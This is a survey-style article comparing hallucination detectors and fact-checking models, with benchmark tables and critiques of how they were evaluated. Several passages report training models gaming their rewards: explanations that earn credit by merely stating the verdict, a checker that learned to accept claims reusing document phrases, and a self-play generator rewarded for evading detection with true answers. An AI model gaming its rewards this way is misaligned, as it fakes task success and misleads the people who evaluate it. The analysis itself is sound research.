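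These figures are average AUROCs on the question-answering datasets. Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of its reply. PRISM and MIND are trained probes, like SAPLMA.

| Detector | Needs | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 68.5 | 63.0 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Text | 73.7 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
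| Perplexity | Probabilities | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| Self-evaluation | Probabilities | 71.6 | 68.5 | 76.9 | 73.9 |
| Semantic entropy | Probabilities | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |
| MIND | Hidden states | 77.5 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 78.3 |
| PRISM | Hidden states | 82.0 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 71.0 |

A trained probe did best on every model, though which probe did best varied. Access to hidden states wasn't enough by itself. CCS, which looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates a statement from its negation, scored between 54 and 62. Among detectors that need no training, perplexity did best on Llama-3.1-8B, and self-evaluation did best on both Qwen models.

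The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on questions from the same dataset, while the other methods had no training. This setup doesn't test whether probes work on new datasets, which is their developers' main worry. The benchmark also includes a "semantic entropy probe" that scored 81.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, far above semantic entropy itself, but this version was trained directly on the correctness labels. A real semantic entropy probe learns to predict entropy from a single answer.

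Rankings also change with the task. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Stated confidence | SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from retrieved documents | 61.2 | 71.3 | 70.8 | 51.3 | 78.0 |
| Summaries | 55.9 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 52.1 | 66.6 |
| Mathematics | 66.4 | 81.0 | 78.3 | 50.9 | 83.3 |
| Scientific theorems | 63.5 | 52.6 | 64.5 | 61.3 | 69.9 |
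| Code | 58.8 | 55.4 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 71.2 |
| Calls to software tools | 54.5 | 66.5 | 83.2 | 60.2 | 93.2 |
| Multilingual reading | 51.1 | 66.1 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 68.2 |

SelfCheckGPT-NLI nearly matches SAPLMA on mathematics but is close to guessing on theorems. On multilingual reading, the best detector is another version of SelfCheckGPT, which scores 73.8 by measuring how similar the sampled texts are.

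Semantic entropy did much worse here than in its better-known results. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues weighted samples by their likelihood, which can let one answer dominate. The weighting would also help explain the score of 50.9 on mathematics, where the answers include long calculations.

Low scores in this benchmark are hard to interpret because the researchers used the test set to decide which end of each detector's scale meant "wrong". An AUROC of 40, which means right answers tend to get higher error scores than wrong ones, becomes 60 when the scale is reversed. No detector can therefore score below 50, and on a small dataset even a useless one will usually score somewhat higher than that. One code dataset had only 33 test answers from Llama-3.2-3B, and the 95% confidence interval for SelfCheckGPT-NLI on it ran from 31 to 76.

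Two of the results fit the argument about repeated errors. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, while TriviaQA's are ordinary trivia. On Llama-3.1-8B, SelfCheckGPT-NLI scored 92.0 on TriviaQA but 66.6 on TruthfulQA, and perplexity's score fell from 91.0 to 61.6. The score for stated confidence fell less, from 82.6 to 71.3.

The other concerns model size. Li and colleagues also ran the detectors on Llama-3.3-70B with seven datasets. On the five for question answering, SelfCheckGPT-NLI averaged 76 with the 8B model and 64.5 with the 70B one. Stated confidence averaged about 72 with both, so it went from the weaker of the two methods to the stronger. Semantic entropy was weak with the 8B model and hardly changed with the 70B one. Even the larger model is from 2024, and the benchmark includes no current frontier model, so these figures can't show how well the methods work on the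 systems most people now use.

Costs differ by a factor of about 100. Li and colleagues timed the detectors on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets, using Llama-3.2-3B:

| Detector | Average time per dataset | Extra answers per example |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 seconds | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 seconds | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 10.9 seconds | 1, very short |
| Self-evaluation | 174 seconds | 1 |
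| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 441 seconds | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 444 seconds | 5 |

Generating the extra answers takes nearly all the time for the last two methods. SAPLMA's figure excludes the time needed to label its training data. A probe is probably the best choice for a company that runs its own model and can label a few thousand answers. A user of a closed model can only ask the model how confident it is or pay for more answers.

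### Detectors for reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, which gives a detector more to compare. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking where the multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four outputs from a small DeepSeek model gave the same wrong answer, New York, so it looked fairly reliable. But one trace identified the company as Smith Barney, another as "Smith & Nance" and a third as part of the advertising firm Ogilvy.

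Their detector, RACE, first uses a small model to cut each trace down to the steps that lead to the answer. It then adds up four scores:

- how far the steps in the main trace contradict those in the sampled traces
- how much the final answers vary
- how poorly the main trace predicts the sampled answers
- what share of the names and other entities in the full trace are missing from the shortened one, as a sign of abandoned guesses

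On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, RACE had an AUROC between 77% and 81% across seven reasoning models. It beat SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that looks only at the final answers, by 1 to 4 points. RACE scored 1 to 3 points lower when it used the full traces instead of shortened ones. But with QwQ-32B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, RACE scored 77%, below the 80% for ordinary semantic entropy.

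Checking the reasoning adds little time once a detector has the extra samples. In a timing test, producing one response took 31 seconds on average, producing it together with the samples took 43, and RACE's own calculations added about 3. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also from 2026, covers detecting hallucinations while the model is still producing the reasoning trace.

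### From a score to a doubtful fact

Most of these detectors return only a number, which gives the user no reason to believe or doubt any particular part of the answer. Detectors that compare repeated answers can provide a little more detail than a probe on the whole answer. For example, one could report that the model gave 1865 three times, 1868 once and 1871 once, and SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence separately.

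Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, try to locate the error more precisely. Their detector, ConFactCheck, questions a model about each key fact in an answer:

1. A program splits the answer into sentences and marks names, dates and numbers as key facts.
2. A small model writes a question for each fact, with that fact as the expected answer.
3. A language model, either the original or a different one, answers the questions with little or no randomness.
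4. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each new answer matches the original fact. A mismatch counts as a hallucination.
5. If they match, a statistical test compares the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. If these are too even, the detector treats the match as a guess and flags the fact anyway.
6. The sentence's score is the share of its facts that the detector has flagged.

ConFactCheck gives an example in which a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in "1978, 1986 and 2006". When asked which years Argentina won, the model answers "1978, 1986 and 2022". The country and the tournament match but the years don't, so ConFactCheck flags the years. This is more useful than scoring the whole sentence, but the detector marks all three years together and can't determine which list is right. If the model had repeated 2006 with high confidence, the detector would have missed the error.

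Gupta and colleagues compared ConFactCheck with other methods that use no outside evidence. The strongest rival was the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples. The figures are AUC-PR:

| Dataset | SelfCheckGPT, Llama-3.1-8B | ConFactCheck, Llama-3.1-8B | SelfCheckGPT, Qwen2.5-7B | ConFactCheck, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (general questions) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
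| WebQA (simple factual questions) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3 biographies | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

ConFactCheck won three of the eight comparisons, tied one and lost four, but it uses less computation. On NQ-Open it needed 3.8 calls to the model on average and took 9.5 seconds with Llama, compared with 20 samples and 13.4 seconds for SelfCheckGPT.

These scores look better than they are, because guessing gets an AUC-PR equal to the share of wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues report that share only for a separate test with three Phi-3 models. The smallest model got 65% of the NQ-Open questions wrong, so guessing would score 0.65, and ConFactCheck scored 0.69. Across the three models and three question sets, ConFactCheck beat guessing by 0.04 to 0.17.

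The check on token probabilities raises Llama's score on WebQA from 0.56 to 0.66. Because the full method needs these probabilities, it doesn't work with a closed model that hides them, unless an open model answers the questions instead.

The choice of key facts matters little. When the researchers replaced the names, dates and numbers with randomly chosen words, the scores changed by at most 0.02. The verdict may therefore depend more on how sure the model is about the subject in general than on finding the exact error. The paper gives examples of flagged facts but doesn't measure how often the flagged fact is the wrong one.

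Gupta and colleagues list one case as a failure of ConFactCheck that is arguably a success. A model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building as the former State, War, and Navy Building, but added that it dated from 1952. It was actually built from 1871 to 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the year, but the reference label marked the answer correct because it named the right building. If the standard is factual correctness, the answer should have been labeled incorrect.

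## How are small models trained to flag and explain errors?

Once a search has found a relevant document, a detector still has to decide whether the document supports the claim. A large language model can do this, but even a short text can require many comparisons. *MiniCheck* counts 26 to 41 facts in each of FActScore's biographies and five passages to compare with each fact, which makes 130 to 205 comparisons for a text of at most 150 words. Researchers have therefore trained smaller models solely to judge whether a document supports a claim. Most return only that judgment, but some newer ones also write an explanation.

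### From AlignScore to ClearCheck

AlignScore (2023) was trained on 4.7 million examples. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), the examples came from datasets for seven language tasks, including entailment, question answering and summarisation. AlignScore's developers converted each example into a pair of texts and a label for how well they match. To check an answer, AlignScore splits the document into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score, and averages these scores. This average can hide an error. If four sentences score 0.95 and a false one scores 0.05, the answer gets 0.77.

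MiniCheck (2024) got better results with far less data by using training examples designed to be harder. One method starts from a claim, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact in it that establish the fact only when read together. For example, one sentence could give Edward Whymper's date of birth and the other the date he climbed the Matterhorn, which together show that he was 25 at the time. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences, and another that leaves one out and so no longer supports the claim. The second method starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarises parts of it, and a program removes sentences from the document one at a time while GPT-4 checks which facts in the summaries still follow.

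The training set had 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from ANLI, a collection of entailment problems that earlier models had got wrong. The best of the original MiniCheck models, with 770 million parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. It checked 13,000 claims for $0.24, while GPT-4 cost $107. MiniCheck returns a score between 0 and 1, usually with a cut-off of 0.5, but doesn't explain its result, which its developers list as a limitation. They later released a version with 7 billion parameters.

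*FactCG* (2025) added claims that depend on several linked facts to its training data. It built these claims from graphs of how the things in a text are connected, so no language model had to decide the labels. One version of the model scored 1.85 points lower on average when trained without them. Like MiniCheck, FactCG returns only a score.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that MiniCheck did much worse than large models on claims that need several steps of reasoning. To train their own checker, ClearCheck, they had a large Llama model take a fact from a Wikipedia article, write a question about it and answer it from another article. They repeated this to build chains of facts across several documents, and the model turned these chains into statements. To make unsupported statements, they removed some of the documents or changed a detail. Adding 25,200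 of these examples to 57,000 from ANLI raised the score on one multi-step test from 75.6 to 81.0.

ClearCheck can give its verdict directly or write out its reasoning first. Seo and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the two, so the advantage of the reasoning is that people can read it and spot mistakes.

### The LLM-AggreFact and HoVer tests

MiniCheck also introduced LLM-AggreFact, now the usual test for these models. It combines ten datasets, later eleven, in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Most of the claims are sentences that models wrote in news summaries, meeting summaries or answers to search queries, and nobody inserted errors on purpose.

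HoVer tests longer chains of reasoning, with claims that can require facts from up to four Wikipedia articles. One claim describes *Tom and Jerry: A Nutcracker Tale*, "released in 1940", as an example of animation. The document has a passage about animation and another about the film that gives its release year as 2007.

Seo and colleagues removed ambiguous items and corrected wrong labels in both tests, and recent studies often use this cleaned version. It is small, with 281 claims from HoVer and between 83 and 93 from each of the other eleven datasets. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it in *FaithLens* to compare their detector with the earlier ones. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over the twelve datasets.

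| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Output | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4,700,000 | Score | 75.6 |
| FactCG | 435 million | 52,000 | Score | 78.2 |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 82,000 | Reasoning and verdict | 80.1 |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 35,000 | Score | 80.7 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 28,600 | Reasoning, explanation and verdict | 86.4 |

FaithLens was trained on part of FactCG's data, so better source material doesn't explain its eight-point lead over FactCG. Model size explains little of the lead either, since the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 79.1 when Si and colleagues trained it on all of FactCG's data with verdicts only.

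### How FaithLens learns to explain

FactCG's data had labels but no explanations. Si and colleagues gave 35,554 of its document–claim pairs to DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large reasoning model. For each pair, the model wrote step-by-step reasoning, an explanation for the reader and a verdict. Three filters then removed two thirds of the results.

**The label filter** discards an example if DeepSeek's verdict differs from the stored label. It removed 14,258 examples, or 40%, which is a lot given that DeepSeek scores 84.4 on the twelve tests. More than half of the pairs came from ANLI, whose problems are hard by design, but some of the stored labels may also be wrong. The filter removes an example whether the error is in DeepSeek's verdict or in the label.

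**The explanation filter** tests whether the explanation makes the correct label more likely. Let D be the document, c the claim, r the reasoning, e the explanation and y the correct label. An example stays if:

PPL(y | D, c, r, e) < PPL(y | D, c, r)

PPL is the perplexity of the label under a Llama-3.1-8B model that has not been trained on this task. If the explanation raises the probability of a one-token label from 0.80 to 0.90, perplexity falls from 1.25 to 1.11 and the example passes. This filter removed another 4,363 examples.

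**The diversity filter** is meant to keep the data from being limited to a few easy kinds of case. A program sorts the document–claim pairs into ten clusters by meaning and picks the most central pair in each. It then puts each candidate example into the prompt as a demonstration and measures the perplexity of the correct label for each of the ten central pairs. The candidate stays if perplexity falls for at least five of them. The filter removed 5,004 examples and left 11,929.

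Si and colleagues trained the Llama model to imitate these examples, then moved to reinforcement learning with 16,714 of FactCG's multi-step claims. For each claim, the model writes seven outputs, and each output gets a reward:

R = R_verdict + R_explanation + R_format

R_verdict is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and R_format is 1 if the output has the required tags. The explanation reward depends on a "novice", M, which is again the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B:

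R_explanation = 1 if M(D, c, e) = y; otherwise 0

The novice model reads the document, the claim and the explanation, but not the reasoning, and gives a verdict. If FaithLens rejects the claim about the Tom and Jerry film and its explanation leads the novice to reject it too, the output gets 3 points. If FaithLens accepts the claim and the novice accepts it too, the output gets only the point for format. The training method, GRPO, then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely. If all seven outputs get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that claim.

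### Accuracy and cost

FaithLens scored 86.4, compared with 86.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 84.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, which generated FaithLens's training examples. The lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, because with so few claims per dataset, sampling error would typically move an average like this by about one point. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the twelve datasets, FaithLens on four, and they tied on HoVer. FaithLens has the higher average because it did much better on two sets of summaries, one of news articles and one of meetings. Its lead of 5.7 points over MiniCheck is far more convincing.

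The general models were also at a disadvantage because their prompts included no worked examples. Seo and colleagues had found that nine such examples helped nearly every model they tried. When Si and colleagues added those examples, GPT-4o's score rose from 76.1 to 82.5 and that of OpenAI's o1 from 76.8 to 85.1. They did not report the same test for GPT-5.2, which might well have overtaken FaithLens with examples.

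FaithLens is much cheaper, though. Checking about 1,200 claims cost $0.10 in computing time, compared with $1.20 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, $15.30 for GPT-5.2 and $140.60 for o1. It costs more than a model of the same size that gives only a verdict, because it has to write the reasoning and explanation first.

Si and colleagues also removed parts of the training procedure to see what each contributed. They used GPT-4.1 to grade the explanations out of 100.

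| Version | Macro-F1 | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Full FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| No label filter | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| No explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| No diversity filter | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| No filters at all | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| No imitation stage | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| No reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| No explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 56.3 | 71.9 |

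The explanation filter and the explanation reward improved the explanations but had little effect on the verdicts. Removing either one lowered the explanation score by 6 or 7 points, but it lowered macro-F1 by less than a point, which could be chance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *MedHal-Loc* that, for medical text, detection scores didn't track how well a detector located the error.

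When a model writes before giving its verdict, most of the gain in accuracy comes from the reasoning. After the imitation stage alone, a model scored 82.6 when it wrote both reasoning and an explanation, 81.2 with only reasoning, and 75.8 with only an explanation.

### Can an explanation earn the reward by stating the verdict?

The novice can give the right label even when the explanation contains no reasons. "The document does not support this claim" would be enough if the novice relied on it, and the novice's prompt tells it to refer to the explanation. Si and colleagues describe no step that first removes the verdict from the explanation. Both FaithLens explanations they print state the verdict, and the one about the Tom and Jerry film ends by saying that the claim "contains information not substantiated by the document".

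If the novice always followed a stated verdict, the explanation reward would count the verdict twice and reward explanations with false reasons. For example, an output could correctly reject the claim but falsely give the film's 1992 release as the reason, and the novice would still reach the right label.

In practice the reward seems to do more than this, since explanation scores fell from 90.4 to 84.7 without it. The imitation stage probably helps too, because the model starts out writing full explanations and GRPO penalizes it for drifting far from that starting point. But the higher scores don't necessarily mean that the model gives better reasons. GPT-4.1 graded partly on how easily a reader could follow the model's conclusion, so explanations might score better just by stating the verdict more plainly.

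The explanation score also depends on which model is the novice. It was 88.4 when Qwen2.5-7B replaced Llama-3.1-8B, and 86.5 with the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2-Think. Si and colleagues suggest that a strong model can ignore a bad explanation and still find the right answer in the document, so bad explanations earn the reward. The same can happen, though less often, with a weak novice like Llama-3.1-8B. It also reads the document, and with only two possible verdicts it will often be right without help.

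A simple check would be to delete any statement of the verdict before the novice reads the explanation. Another would be to replace the whole explanation with one fixed sentence stating the verdict and measure how much of the reward remains.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which an explanation has to help an observer predict the model's answer to a slightly different input. Suppose the claim about the Tom and Jerry film were changed to give its year as 2007 instead of 1940. An observer who knew that FaithLens had flagged the year as wrong could predict that it would accept the revised claim, while one who knew only the verdict could not.

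### How good are the explanations?

GPT-4.1 graded each explanation from 1 to 5 on readability, helpfulness and informativeness, and Si and colleagues converted the grades to percentages.

| Text graded | Readability | Helpfulness | Informativeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's explanations | 98.8 | 98.2 | 86.1 | 94.4 |
| FaithLens's explanations | 92.4 | 93.4 | 85.4 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o's explanations | 94.4 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 84.1 |
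| ClearCheck's reasoning | 85.2 | 79.0 | 67.8 | 77.3 |
| FaithLens's reasoning | 81.4 | 76.6 | 68.4 | 75.5 |

FaithLens comes close to GPT-5.2 on informativeness but is clearly behind on the other two measures. The comparison with ClearCheck is a little unfair, because ClearCheck's reasoning was never meant as an explanation for readers. FaithLens's own reasoning scores even lower.

These grades cover only explanations of correct verdicts. With a macro-F1 of 86.4, FaithLens gets roughly one verdict in seven wrong. The ungraded explanations of those wrong verdicts are the most likely to do harm, because a fluent reason may persuade a user to reject a sound claim or accept a false one. Users who don't already know whether a verdict is right can't tell whether the average grades apply to its explanation.

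GPT-4.1's grading prompt also stated that the verdict was correct, and none of the three criteria directly measures whether the explanation is true. A detailed explanation with an invented quotation could score well on informativeness if GPT-4.1 did not detect the invention.

GPT-4.1 may favour its own writing. It gave its own explanations 99.8 for readability, while a second judge, GPT-5-mini, gave them 95.3. FaithLens averaged 90.4 with each judge, but GPT-5.2's average fell to 92.0 with GPT-5-mini, so the size of the gap between FaithLens and GPT-5.2 depends on the judge.

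Three students also compared explanations from FaithLens and GPT-4o for 120 claims, ten from each dataset. They saw the explanations in random order, and the majority vote decided each comparison.

| Criterion | FaithLens better | Tie | GPT-4o better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Informativeness | 47% | 41% | 12% |

The students agreed with GPT-4.1 on all three criteria, preferring GPT-4o for readability and FaithLens for the other two. This agreement makes the automatic grades more believable. But GPT-4o was one of the weaker general models by those grades, so the result doesn't show how human readers would compare FaithLens with GPT-5.2.

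### A document and a claim, but no question

None of these checkers takes the user's question as a separate input. Another program must first merge the question and answer into one claim, and the checker can't detect when that claim misstates the question. A true but irrelevant answer also passes if the document supports it.

Si and colleagues report that FaithLens doesn't need claims to be rewritten so that each makes sense alone. When they had GPT-4.1 do this, the score stayed at 86.4. But the tests can hardly show such a need, because Seo and colleagues had removed statements that depend on context, which are common in answers to real questions. Before cleaning the labels, they had a language model look at each statement without its document, and they discarded those it found ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't identify "this".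 That step removed about 42% of the statements they had collected.

FaithLens also applies the faithfulness standard, so it flags true claims that the document doesn't support. One test claim is that two American laws, the Lanham Act and the FTC Act, prohibit unfair or deceptive advertising. The document discusses the FTC Act but never mentions the Lanham Act, so FaithLens correctly rejects the claim, even though the Lanham Act does prohibit false advertising. A user who wanted to know whether the answer was true would need a different document, and FaithLens doesn't search for one.

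### Successors in 2026

Some new checkers still give only a verdict. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, use about 1% of the labelled data and report better F1 scores on LLM-AggreFact than strong earlier methods. Other checkers also give some form of explanation, and differ mainly in what they are rewarded for during training.

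*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale before its verdict. On the original LLM-AggreFact, the model's balanced accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 77.4% for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. The smaller model had an advantage, though, because its training data came from the development half of the same benchmark.

Without the rationale, the same model scored 57.5%. Rao and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential, but the drop is suspiciously large. On scientific claims, the model without a rationale scored 21.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in its training or output format. The original MiniCheck had fewer parameters and no rationale, yet scored 74.7% on an earlier version of the test. ClearCheck was equally accurate with and without written reasoning.

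Rao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with rewards for the verdict and the format but none for the quality of the rationale. Balanced accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.2%. The model had learned a shortcut, often accepting claims because they reused phrases from the document.

*SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model by directly rewarding the parts of its explanation. The model matches pieces of the claim to pieces of the document, reasons through them, gives a confidence level, and names the type of error with a suggested fix. The format, matching and reasoning determine 70% of the main reward, and the verdict and diagnosis determine the other 30%. An output with good reasoning and a wrong verdict earns about 0.63, compared with about 0.28 for one with poor reasoning and a right verdict.

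This closes the loophole of simply stating the verdict, but an explanation can evidently have every part in place and still lead to the wrong verdict. During training, the score for matching text rose to 0.997 out of 1, yet macro-F1 rose only from 64.9 to 69.0. MiniCheck scored 81.2 on the same cleaned tests with two more datasets included. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from their much smaller training set.

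They also report that their model learned nothing in 350 steps when it was rewarded only for the verdict, because most outputs earned 0 and rewards varied too little within each group. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation. If 37% of outputs earn the reward at the start, as they estimate, all eight outputs would earn the same reward in only about 3% of groups of eight.

*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) applies a similar approach to a 2-billion-parameter detector. The detector first learns to give a verdict and an error type, then a full diagnosis with evidence. The rewards cover the verdict, the error type and the format, with a penalty for repetition.

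The closest rival to FaithLens comes from Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*. They start with two copies of one small model. One copy, the generator, writes answers that a document doesn't support, and the other, the detector, tries to catch them. If the detector catches a share p of its attempts at an answer, the generator's reward is:

R = 1 − p if p > 0; otherwise 0

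The generator gets the highest reward for answers that the detector catches only occasionally. The detector then trains on these answers and is rewarded for correct verdicts, and the cycle repeats. Before the first cycle, the detector trains on reasoning written by Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than the one that wrote FaithLens's examples. The researchers kept only reasoning that identified every error people had marked in a set of training answers.

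The generator soon learned to write true answers, which the detector correctly didn't flag, and it was rewarded for avoiding detection. Yang and colleagues added a rule that an answer earns a reward only if it omits the correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the document. When they checked answers by hand, the number containing a real error rose from none out of ten without the rule to nine with it.

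After two rounds, a 4-billion-parameter detector scored 84.4 on the eleven cleaned LLM-AggreFact datasets. Yang and colleagues compare this with 86.4 for FaithLens, but that figure also includes HoVer. On the same eleven datasets, FaithLens averages 86.8, which is 2.4 points higher than the detector. Much of this gap may come from size, since a 3-billion-parameter version of FaithLens averages 83.7. When the generator stayed fixed, the detector's score fell to 73.6 in the second round.

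Yang and colleagues didn't grade the detector's written reasoning, so their result doesn't show whether that reasoning would help a reader. The strongest general model in their comparison was GPT-5.2, which is now a year old.

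## What can an explanation say, and does it match the verdict?

FaithLens explains its verdicts in a few sentences of prose, but an explanation can take other forms. Suppose a user asks whether the Alps or the Pyrenees are longer, and the model answers "The Pyrenees are longer." A detector could explain the error in any of these ways:

| Form | Explanation | What it lets a user do | What it leaves out |
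|---|---|---|---|
| Marked span | "**The Pyrenees** are longer." | See which words to doubt | Why they are wrong |
| Error type | Wrong entity | Sort and count similar errors | Where the error is and what the right answer would be |
| Short description | "The answer names the Pyrenees, but the Alps are the longer range." | Understand the mistake | Proof |
| Cited evidence | Encyclopedia entries that give about 1,200 km for the Alps and under 500 km for the Pyrenees | Check the verdict | The comparison, which the user has to make |
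| Corrected answer | "The Alps are longer." | Use the answer straight away | Any reason to believe it |

A detector can also combine forms, as FactCHD's evidence chains do.

Omissions are hard to explain by marking spans of the answer. If the user asks for the lengths of two mountain ranges and the model gives only the length of the Alps, the answer has no wrong words to mark. An error type can show that something is missing, but not what. A description can name the missing length, and a corrected answer can supply it.

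Spans can be unclear even when the error is in the text. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document in which police investigate Philips over its sales on Amazon, then let the company continue operating. A summary describes Amazon as "ordered by the police to cease operations". If a detector marks that phrase, a reader might think someone other than the police gave the order. Splitting the summary into claims doesn't fully solve this. The claim "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" is false, but marking it as false doesn't show whether the mistake is the company, the police or the order. A description can correct both errors by stating that the company was Philips and that the police let it continue operating.

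### Marked words and error types in FICLE

*Neural models for Factual Inconsistency Classification with Explanations* (Raha, Choudhary and colleagues, 2023) presents FICLE, an early dataset of structured explanations. It has 8,055 pairs from FEVER, each made up of a false claim and a Wikipedia sentence that contradicts it, called the context. In one pair, the claim is that *The Invention of Lying* "is only a book", while the context describes it as a 2009 comedy film.

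Four annotators marked the conflicting words in both sentences and recorded which part of the claim was wrong. They assigned each error one of five types. If the error concerned an entity, they also gave it one of 20 broad labels, such as "entertainment", and one of 60 narrow labels, such as "movie". The F1 scores below are for the best model.

| Type | Example of a conflict | Share of dataset | F1 |
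|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic relation | Book and film, or giraffe and animal | 60% | 0.92 |
| Negation | "A reboot" and "not a reboot" | 20% | 0.86 |
| Set-based | Emma Stone and a cast list without her | 8% | 0.65 |
| Gradable | Hot and cold | 7% | 0.78 |
| Simple | Pass and fail | 5% | 0.81 |

Raha and colleagues trained four small models to work in sequence. The first finds the conflicting words, the second uses them to predict the error type and the faulty part of the claim, and the last two predict the broad and narrow entity labels. The best version got the error type right 87% of the time, compared with about 62% for choosing "taxonomic relation" every time. It did worse on set-based errors, labelling 17 of the 45 as taxonomic relations. The paper reports an F1 of 0.65 for set-based errors, but its breakdown of the model's mistakes implies only 0.56.

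Finding the exact words was harder. For the Wikipedia sentences, the overlap between the model's spans and the annotators' was 0.65, measured as the number of words in both spans divided by the number in either. But the annotators' spans overlapped with each other by only 0.76 on a sample of 500, so much of the shortfall may come from unclear boundaries. The model did worse on long spans. The reference spans it got right averaged about three words, compared with eight to nine for those it got wrong.

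Every claim in FICLE is false, so the models were not tested on detecting whether a claim contains an error. Each claim also comes with a single context sentence, while the answer about the Pyrenees might need one for each length. "Taxonomic relation" covers so many kinds of mistake that the label would mean little to most users.

### Listing every error in free text

Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped the fixed categories and had models describe each inconsistency in their own words. Their test, FINAL, has 1,405 pairs of documents and summaries, 284 of which have no inconsistencies. The pairs come from DeFacto, a dataset in which people had explained what was wrong with each faulty summary. Only about a quarter of those explanations were usable without changes. Many of the others combined several errors, so the researchers rewrote them as separate descriptions.

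They then had a language model suggest errors that the DeFacto annotators might have missed, and reviewed its suggestions by hand. This raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131 and revealed errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto had labelled as consistent. Two people who labelled the same 150 examples agreed on 88% of their decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73.

In one example, the document says that Neil Armstrong was 38, Buzz Aldrin was 39, and the Moon landing came four days after the 16 July 1969 launch. The summary says that both men were 39 and the landing was on 16 July. A model should list these two errors, and GPT-4o then matches its list against the human list. Suppose the model finds the wrong age, misses the wrong date, and wrongly lists the omission of the launch site as an error. One of its two descriptions is right, so precision is 0.5, and it found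 one of the two errors, so recall is also 0.5.

People did the same matching on 140 examples. Compared with theirs, GPT-4o's matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92, so faulty matching probably explains little of the models' low scores. These are the results when the models reasoned step by step before listing errors:

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
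| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The four models had an average F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.55 when they first split the summary into claims, as FActScore does. All four date from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

Asking for a verdict before a list of errors lowered the average to 0.54, because the models passed too many faulty summaries. The F1 for the verdict rose when the researchers ignored the direct verdict and counted a summary as inconsistent if the model listed any error. Looking for specific errors seems to have made the models check more thoroughly.

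The errors models missed most often were true facts that the document didn't contain. For example, one summary names the asteroid Ryugu, while its document mentions only "an asteroid". When annotators replaced such facts with false ones, the models caught 88% of the false versions. This suggests that the models relied partly on their own knowledge, even though the task was to check the summary against the document. Accepting "Ryugu" would not be a mistake if the task were to check whether statements are true, so these scores probably understate how well the models find false statements.

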